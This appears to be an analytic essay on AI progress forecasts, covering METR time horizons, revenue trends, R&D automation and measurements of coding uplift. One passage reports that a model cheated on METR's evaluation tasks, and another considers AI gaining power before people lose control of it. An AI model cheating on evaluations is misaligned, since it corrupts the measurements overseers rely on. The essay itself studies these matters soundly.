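It is also unclear what time horizon an AI needs to be an Automated Coder (AC). In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his own doubling time, this change alone moves his AC forecast about six months earlier. No one has observed an AC, so he had to infer the requirement from how useful weaker models seemed. This threshold is hard to set, which is one reason the AI Futures Project later turned to coding uplift.

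### Does each doubling get easier?

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1,

where D is the length of the first doubling. However large n is, the total stays below 10 × D. With D at four months, the horizon would pass every finite length by August 2029.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the effect is small at first. Starting from 16 hours, agents reach tasks of one work-month in 12 months instead of 13.5, and tasks of one work-year in 21 months instead of 28. But they reach 80,000 hours, a 40-year career, in 29 months instead of 49. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the date at which task length becomes infinite moves from August 2029 to December 2032. METR's data are much too noisy to distinguish these rates, because the first three doublings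 would take 11.4 months at 5% and 10.8 months at 10%. Forecasts that rely on superexponential growth are therefore very sensitive to a parameter that nobody can yet measure.

One argument for superexponential growth is that an AI able to match people on projects of any length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt suggests this could happen because an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep working, so extra length adds little difficulty beyond some point.

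Suppose an agent makes errors at a constant rate and a task fails at the first error the agent doesn't repair. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, raising this to 95% halves the rate of fatal errors and doubles the horizon. The next doubling requires another 2.5 percentage points, and the one after that 1.25. If the repair rate rose by a constant number of points each month, every doubling would take half as long as the last. But the repair rate could rise more slowly as the remaining errors become harder to catch, which would cancel this acceleration. Greenblatt thinks the superexponential phase has already begun for software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, where agents can most easily find their own mistakes.

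The historical series gives less support. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data end before most of the recent acceleration. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. The scenario's superexponential curve put that horizon at four hours at the end of 2025. If Naam's figure for Mythos Preview is right, the horizon reached four hours only a few months late, though on a revised set of tasks.

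However, a faster pace doesn't imply that the curve will keep steepening. *METR Time Horizons*, like Kokotajlo, attributes the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning, and it predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

Uneven task difficulty could also make AI progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AIs. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

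But on Lee's figures, the horizon doubled every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, when it was mostly in this easy stretch, and every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, after it had left it. The easy stretch therefore can't explain the recent acceleration. However, one increase in pace doesn't show that the pace will keep increasing.

### Noise at the long end

The latest estimates of task length are the least certain. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and more often had to guess how long they would take a person. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee reports that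 METR's David Rein urged readers to take the warnings about noise seriously.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard. He argues that it doesn't measure reliable performance, and that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. An 80% horizon can remain measurable after the 50% horizon has become too long for the tasks to measure, so the 80% horizon is a better series to extrapolate for now.

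Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule could move a forecast by a year and a half.

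The human times are uncertain too. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) calls the group of human testers very small and biased. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

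An error of a constant factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so it shifts a forecast by only about five months at the current pace. An error that grows with task length would matter more because it would bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had introduced such an error by assigning stronger testers to the harder tasks.

### Different work, different horizons

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Witkin notes that METR lists other differences from real work: agents don't have to coordinate with anyone, they seldom have to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely does much harm. Most projects that take people months involve working with colleagues. A one-year horizon on METR's tasks would therefore not show whether an agent could do a researcher's job for a year, with or without a manager's feedback.

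METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths were very different, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and finds a horizon of 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. A language model estimated how long the tasks take humans, so the growth rate is more informative than the horizon's length.

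Even within software, the horizon depends heavily on the type of task. In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than METR's. He had expected it to be about four times longer. He put the 50% horizon on these tasks between a month and several years, but thought the 90% horizon was much shorter. On such tasks, an agent can write a set of tests and then improve its program against them for as long as the budget lasts, so it can usually recover from a bad decision.

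In Greenblatt's trials for Redwood Research, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two software projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 years. But on a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or choosing which to pursue. Greenblatt thinks the horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than METR's.

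Naam finds a much larger gap. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work to calculate 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Converting capability-index scores into METR horizons gives estimates 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

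Part of this gap arises because METR's testers resemble new hires who have never seen the project. Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster, the remaining gap at OpenAI would be about threefold, close to Greenblatt's estimate, although his applies to 50% success.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in forecasts based on METR's trend. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports substantial progress on longer tasks. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

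Fitting METR's curve to these two pairs of figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, which is close to METR's pace. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks are too few for a precise estimate, especially at lengths so far below two hours, but the calculation suggests that both claims can be true because the agents became much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones.

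Some of those failures probably have little to do with task length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

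METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing experiments is what limits AI research, a time horizon measured on software tasks will reach a work-year well before AI can automate the research.

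### What if compute growth slows?

The horizon grew while developers were rapidly buying more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what would happen if that growth slowed. They write the horizon as

Y = F(A × C),

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. Progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments, E:

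dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. If E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in this model that requires F to be a power law. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute. If compute starts growing half as fast, the horizon's doubling time rises from, for example, seven months to fourteen.

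Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes that use nearly the same algorithms. Tenfold more training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. A single slope fitted both families well over four orders of magnitude, but gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, as they do in the Llama models' ECI scores. Adding human researchers to the theoretical model changed the result only slightly, so that halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

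Under OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it predicts a one-month horizon seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is further from one month, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

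The recent acceleration makes these delays much shorter. At four months per doubling, the 50% horizon reaches a work-month in May 2027, before the slowdown begins, and the 80% horizon reaches it around January 2028. A slowdown would then mainly delay horizons of a year or more. The model explains the acceleration less convincingly, because it assumes that the horizon and compute had both been growing at constant rates.

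Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiments, not researchers' labour, limit algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. If AI labour can substitute for experimental compute, the horizon could keep growing quickly even after growth in compute slows.

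## Does revenue measure how close transformative AI is?

Time horizons are measured on self-contained tasks that don't involve colleagues, vague instructions or mistakes with serious consequences. Customers take all of these into account when they decide whether AI is worth paying for, so revenue reflects how useful AI is in real work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. If a company pays more for AI, it is probably getting more out of it. Price and value can differ, but Todd thinks competition from open models usually keeps the price below the value. Revenue also pays for more chips, which help to produce the next model.

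Anthropic's revenue comes from many separate buyers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* counts 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 each and about 250 worth at least $10 million over the past year. A developer could still inflate its sales by charging less than its costs. Anthropic doesn't seem to do this on a large scale, since *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating margin of 15% before stock-based pay and charitable charges. A small part of its revenue is weak evidence of usefulness at work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers.

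### Extending revenue to the size of the world economy

AI companies can't earn much more than the whole world produces, so revenue has a natural ceiling. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project gave a simple example. If AI revenue is $20 billion a year and grows 4.1-fold annually, it reaches $100 trillion, roughly world output, after

ln(100,000 ÷ 20) / ln 4.1 = 6.0 years.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate:

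| Annual growth | Years to $100 trillion | Date, starting from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.8 | autumn 2033 |
| 4.1x | 6.0 | end of 2031 |
| 10x | 3.7 | summer 2029 |

The exact ceiling hardly matters, because using Mint's figure of $118 trillion for world output adds only about six weeks at 4.1-fold growth. Comparing revenue with world output is also imprecise, since output counts only the value each company adds, while revenue counts everything it sells. When a software firm pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays a cloud provider, adding up their revenues counts some of the same dollars twice.

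Daniel Kokotajlo gave this method some weight in December, but less than his group's full model.

### Whose revenue?

Anthropic has published its figures in filings for its stock market listing. OpenAI's recent figures come from press reports.

| Company | Figure for 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third | company filing |
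| Anthropic | run rate of $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion on 31 October | company filing |
| OpenAI | revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter | unnamed person, reported by Bloomberg |
| OpenAI | run rate near $50 billion in September | Financial Times report |
| OpenAI | run rate of $70 billion expected by the end of the year | Bloomberg report |

In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) had cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's run rate close to $70 billion already. The lower September figure in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) is more plausible. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is an annual rate of $40 billion, and even with growth of nearly 50% a quarter, the run rate would have been only about $45 billion in September.

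A run rate also depends on how a company calculates it. The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic annualises the last 28 days of usage fees and a single month of subscriptions. This multiplies the usage fees by about thirteen, so an unusually busy four weeks can raise the figure considerably. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently in the past. Adding their figures together therefore gives only a rough total.

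The choice of company can double the length of a forecast. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would grow from $81 billion to $100 trillion in 3.1 years. OpenAI's revenue, starting at $50 billion and growing 3.5-fold a year, would take 6.1 years to reach $100 trillion.

Using the whole sector's revenue avoids choosing a company, but its growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. By Todd's figures, revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third,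 only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year after overtaking OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's pace. It slowed in the third quarter, when its revenue grew 47%, down from 144% in the second quarter. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50%. Their combined revenue grew at a pace of about 4.7-fold a year, the same as Todd's figure for the sector in 2025.

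### Will growth slow as the companies get bigger?

Eli Lifland called it a really bad assumption that revenue will keep growing at a constant percentage rate, because young companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger. Past start-ups are no better as a guide to AGI, because none has grown to the size of the world economy, and a forecaster who relied on them would conclude that AGI will never arrive.

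A participant in the same discussion proposed looking for unusually persistent growth, such as revenue that still more than doubles each year at around $100 billion. Most companies find one successful product and then improve it gradually. If an AI company keeps growing at that pace, each generation of models is probably opening up new uses. Anthropic is close to passing this test, since its third-quarter growth of 47% is equivalent to 4.7-fold growth over a year.

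But a recent slowdown may not show up in a quarterly figure. Blodget (2026) argued in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic barely grew between July and September, and that most of the third quarter's increase over the second came from growth before July. Run rates partly support this. They rose from $65 billion at the end of July, as reported by Bloomberg, to $71 billion two months later, a pace of only 1.7-fold a year. But in October alone the run rate rose by $10 billion, a pace of almost fivefold a year. A few months of data are too noisy to show which pace will last.

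Even a gradual slowdown in growth can change the forecast substantially. At 4.7-fold annual growth, Anthropic's revenue doubles 2.2 times a year and would reach $100 trillion in 4.6 years. If the number of doublings per year falls by 20% annually, reaching $100 trillion takes more than eleven years. If it falls by 30% annually, revenue never exceeds about $14 trillion.

### Cheap AI and scarce chips

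Competition can lower revenue even while AI becomes more useful. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so lower prices explain little of the fall in growth from 144%. But the estimate leaves out customers who moved to a cheaper rival, and the Straits Times reports that OpenAI cut its prices aggressively.

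Low prices also make it harder to choose a revenue threshold. Todd estimates that Anthropic's tools can do an hour-long coding task for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. If AI took over all such work at that price and customers bought no more of it than before, AI revenue would be 1% of the wages it replaced. A forecaster who waited for revenue to match the wage bill, as Erdil did with NVIDIA's revenue, could then miss full automation. But people usually buy more work when it gets cheaper, which would make up some of the difference.

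Scarce chips would push prices up. Todd expects that if AI could match human remote workers within the next four years, renting a chip might cost as much as the labour it replaced. An NVIDIA H100 rents for about $2 an hour, while a typical American white-collar worker costs about $50. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose 30% in four months.

Todd estimates that the world's chips could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. At $50 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, that work would be worth $10 trillion. So although world output is a clear ceiling for revenue, revenue from AI as good as a human remote worker might be less than a tenth of world output until companies built more chips.

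The supply of chips already limits sales. Todd thought Anthropic couldn't keep tripling its revenue every three months, as it had in early 2026, because there wasn't enough computing power. Anthropic later bought computing power on short contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term deals. During a shortage like this, revenue growth partly measures how many chips a company can get, and it leaves out demand the company can't serve.

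Dividing revenue by computing power corrects for some of this. Epoch AI found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the leading companies' revenue grows 4.7-fold, either they earn more from each unit of computing power or they are using a larger share of the world's chips to serve customers. Only the first would be evidence that AI has become more useful.

### Research that nobody pays for

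No customer pays for the work when Anthropic uses Claude to design its next model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks the recent acceleration is visible only if one counts the companies' unreleased models.

Moving chips from customers to research could even lower revenue at first, because a chip running an experiment can't be used to serve customers. A company that expected AI research to speed up dramatically soon would have a strong reason to do this, so revenue might grow slowly just as takeoff began. Better models should eventually bring in more customers, but the company has to finish, test and release them first. In a takeoff that lasts months, the extra sales could come too late to serve as a warning.

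### Revenue and the ECI

The AI Futures Project now uses revenue as one of three ways to estimate when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. It relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue, R, to the ECI instead of to the calendar:

R = R₀ × 10^((ECI − ECI₀)/15),

where R₀ and ECI₀ are today's values. Every 15 points multiply revenue by ten, so each point adds about 17%, and revenue doubles every 4.5 points. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold. If a shortage of data centres slows the index to 10 points a year, revenue grows 4.6-fold, and if AI research automation speeds it up to 30 points, revenue grows a hundredfold. A calendar trend can't respond to such changes.

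But the formula leaves out other influences on revenue. A company can also earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, or by raising prices without improving its models. The group also admits that the true relation may not be exponential. Past data can't show whether it is, because the ECI and the logarithm of revenue both rose fairly steadily, so a trend based only on the date would fit about as well. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected this to slow and put the current rate at 5- to 7-fold a year. The third quarter's 4.7-fold pace was slightly below that range.

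Nobody knows what revenue corresponds to AC, either. AC concerns software engineering at one company, so it could arrive long before AI earns a large share of world output. If a forecaster's guess for the revenue at AC is ten times too high, the forecast puts AC 15 ECI points too high, which makes it one year too late at the recent pace. Lifland thought the time horizon required for AC was about as clear as the required revenue, and perhaps slightly clearer.

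### Would the economy show a takeoff in time?

Some forecasters track the growth of the whole economy instead of the AI industry's revenue. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP could lag so far behind AI's abilities that it wouldn't reflect the most important events. AI could become powerful enough for people to lose control of it before economic growth speeds up at all. It could do research, hack computers and gain political influence without first automating farms, shops and factories.

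AI revenue would also be hard to see in output statistics until late in a takeoff. Anthropic and OpenAI now have a combined annual revenue run rate of about $130 billion, or 0.1% of world output. If this grew 4.7-fold a year, it would equal 2.5% of today's output after two years, 12% after three and 54% after four. These sales would partly replace existing spending, so they would add less than these amounts to measured growth. Statistics offices also publish figures late and often revise them.

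The case for output is that it covers what most people want from the economy, including food, housing, medicine and transport. Cotra defines transformative AI by its economic effect, so a benchmark score alone can't show that AI is transformative. A rise in output also means that people have overcome practical obstacles that benchmarks leave out, such as reorganising businesses and building machines. Output is close to the quantity we want to forecast if the question is when AI will make the world much richer. But it is probably the worst of the quantities considered so far for warning of when AI companies might automate their own research.

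### Faster progress, slower sales

In his November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) had reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The slower revenue growth evidently hadn't reassured Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board. In the same interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers didn't slow down.

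The two comparisons conflict partly because they cover different periods. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier, while the reports of slowing growth compared the third quarter with the second. Over the full year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, which is faster than the ninefold growth of its run rate during 2025.

Some of the progress that METR measured was also in models that customers can't buy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's evidence included test scores from three internal models that were better than any public model. This could explain why sales grew more slowly in the third quarter, along with the chip shortage and competition from OpenAI.

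These explanations still leave a large gap. If Anthropic's progress had doubled from 15 to 30 ECI points a year, the AI Futures Project's formula would predict that revenue would grow a hundredfold, about eight times the actual increase. A less dramatic explanation is that AI has improved fastest at work that is easy to test, where METR's estimate applies best, while customers pay for many other kinds of work. If unreleased models account for most of the gap, Anthropic's revenue should grow faster once it can sell them and has enough chips to run them. The Business Times reports that Anthropic released new versions of Mythos and Fable on 9 November and lowered Fable's price because some companies were cutting their AI spending.

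## How much of the work of AI research do AIs do?

Revenue leaves out the work that Claude does on its own successor, so the evidence about that work comes from companies' records, staff surveys and a few experiments. People often confuse four measures:

- The share of code written by AI counts lines and ignores the time people spend planning, reading and fixing them.
- The share of research tasks led by AI counts pieces of work that an AI mostly completes while a person supervises.
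- Self-reported uplift is the factor by which people believe AI speeds up their own work.
- Experimentally measured uplift comes from timing people on tasks with AI and on comparable tasks without it.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, with 8 spent typing code, 12 designing, reading and debugging it, and 20 reading papers, planning experiments and attending meetings. If AI then writes 80% of the lines, the researcher saves 6.4 hours of typing but spends 3 extra hours checking them. The same work takes 36.6 hours instead of 40, so research output rises by 9%, an uplift of 1.09x.

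Even if coding took no time, this researcher would only double their output, because the other 20 hours of work would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more.

### Code shares

Google is a real example of the same gap. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By spring 2025 the share was over 30%, but Pichai estimated that engineering speed had increased by about 10%.

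The share is much higher at Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This was a large change in how Anthropic's engineers work, but the share is now a poor quantity to extrapolate because it can rise by less than 20 percentage points more, and it could reach 100% while people still decide what to build and check every line.

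### The tasks that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

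Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work that month was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other work records, using its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists. A consistently lenient rater would exaggerate the level more than the trend. Leniency alone probably can't explain the rise from under 1% to 26%.

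The rise is harder to translate into a change in output. If people lead 100 tasks a month and Claude adds 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the tasks. The index would also be 26% if Claude had instead taken over 26 of the original 100 tasks.

Extrapolating the index is also risky. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Such dates depend on the curve the forecaster assumes. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% around the end of 2027. An S-curve through the same two points, in which the odds that Claude leads a task grow at a constant rate, reaches 90% around February 2027. People would still be supervising at 90% AL4, so a forecaster would need another assumption to get from there to full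 automation.

### Trials that developers no longer want to join

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is still the best-known measurement of uplift. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes it, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks, most an hour or two long, from their own to-do lists. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

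The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but there was a large gap between how much people thought the tools helped and the measured effect. The study covered early-2025 tools and people working on mature projects they knew very well, where AI had little room to help. The result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but much better evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

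METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten developers from the original trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The central estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include a possible slowdown.

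Both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. With AI, the work takes 15 hours instead of 20, an uplift of 1.33x. But if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no uplift.

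Agents also make time harder to measure, since developers often work on something else while an agent runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable for these reasons. METR has considered assigning developers, instead of individual tasks, to the AI or no-AI condition. That would stop developers from choosing convenient tasks, but it would make recruitment harder still, because half of them would have to give up AI completely.

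### What staff report

Surveys are easier to run and give much higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI and how much faster they worked. The answers can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. With AI, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand and that they would otherwise never have built. The added value may be small despite the large speed-up on that task.

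According to ClawdBytes (2026), respondents reported a median speed-up of 3x but a median gain in value of between 1.4x and 2x. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains, possibly because they knew how much too high such estimates had been in the trial.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger and larger gains:

- wunan, a LessWrong user, cites a survey in an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of the model reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x.
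- In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about 4x with Mythos Preview, as gentic.news reports.
- Users of the later Mythos 5 reported about 6x.
- By autumn 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported about 12x on average, according to The Indian Express.

METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before the last of these figures appeared. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the survey of model use provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster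 engineer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor, since producing twelve times as many changes may only lengthen the queue for review.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was already sceptical of the fourfold figure, and says better measurement is hard but possible. The surveys are still useful for direction, because they all agree on it and it would be odd for reported uplift to rise from 2x to 12x if the newer models helped no more than the old ones. They are much less trustworthy as estimates of the size of the uplift.

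### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research this implies without asking people. He stressed that some of his colleagues disagreed with his answer.

His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs two inputs:

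research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1−a).

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, *a* is 0.5. If AI helps with nothing else, writing eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. The two could be more like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless alone, or more like butter and margarine, where either will do. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, which is low for shoes and high for butter and margarine. It assumes that researchers divide their time in the most productive way. For an eightfold rise in code, his equations give:

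| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the speed-up per hour and the time spent coding offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as AI makes it faster, so only an enormous speed-up per hour could have produced eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they code most of the week, and a much smaller speed-up is enough.

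The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task with AI as without it, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code as before and an uplift of 2.1x. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code and the newer models were not much wordier.

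AI also makes it easy to write code that barely matters. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6x. Much of the new code may also belong to products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers but don't advance research directly. And researchers may code more than is good for their research because they enjoy it, or because the company can see and reward it.

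Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone speed up researchers by about 2.5x. Given the doubts about the value of the extra code, a range of 1.6x to 2.8x seems reasonable for Anthropic in mid-2026. This range is well above what METR measured among open-source developers with older tools and well below what Anthropic's staff reported. AI progress would speed up less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing power.

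### A forecast with three parameters

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update turns coding uplift into a date for the Automated Coder (AC). If U is the uplift today, U* the uplift that an AC would provide, and D the time in which uplift minus one doubles, then

time to AC = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's medians of 2x, 20x and five months give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. Using the full model's 32x instead of 20x would add less than four months. Kokotajlo prefers 20x because AIs can replace people at coding work even if they do it less efficiently, a possibility the full model leaves out.

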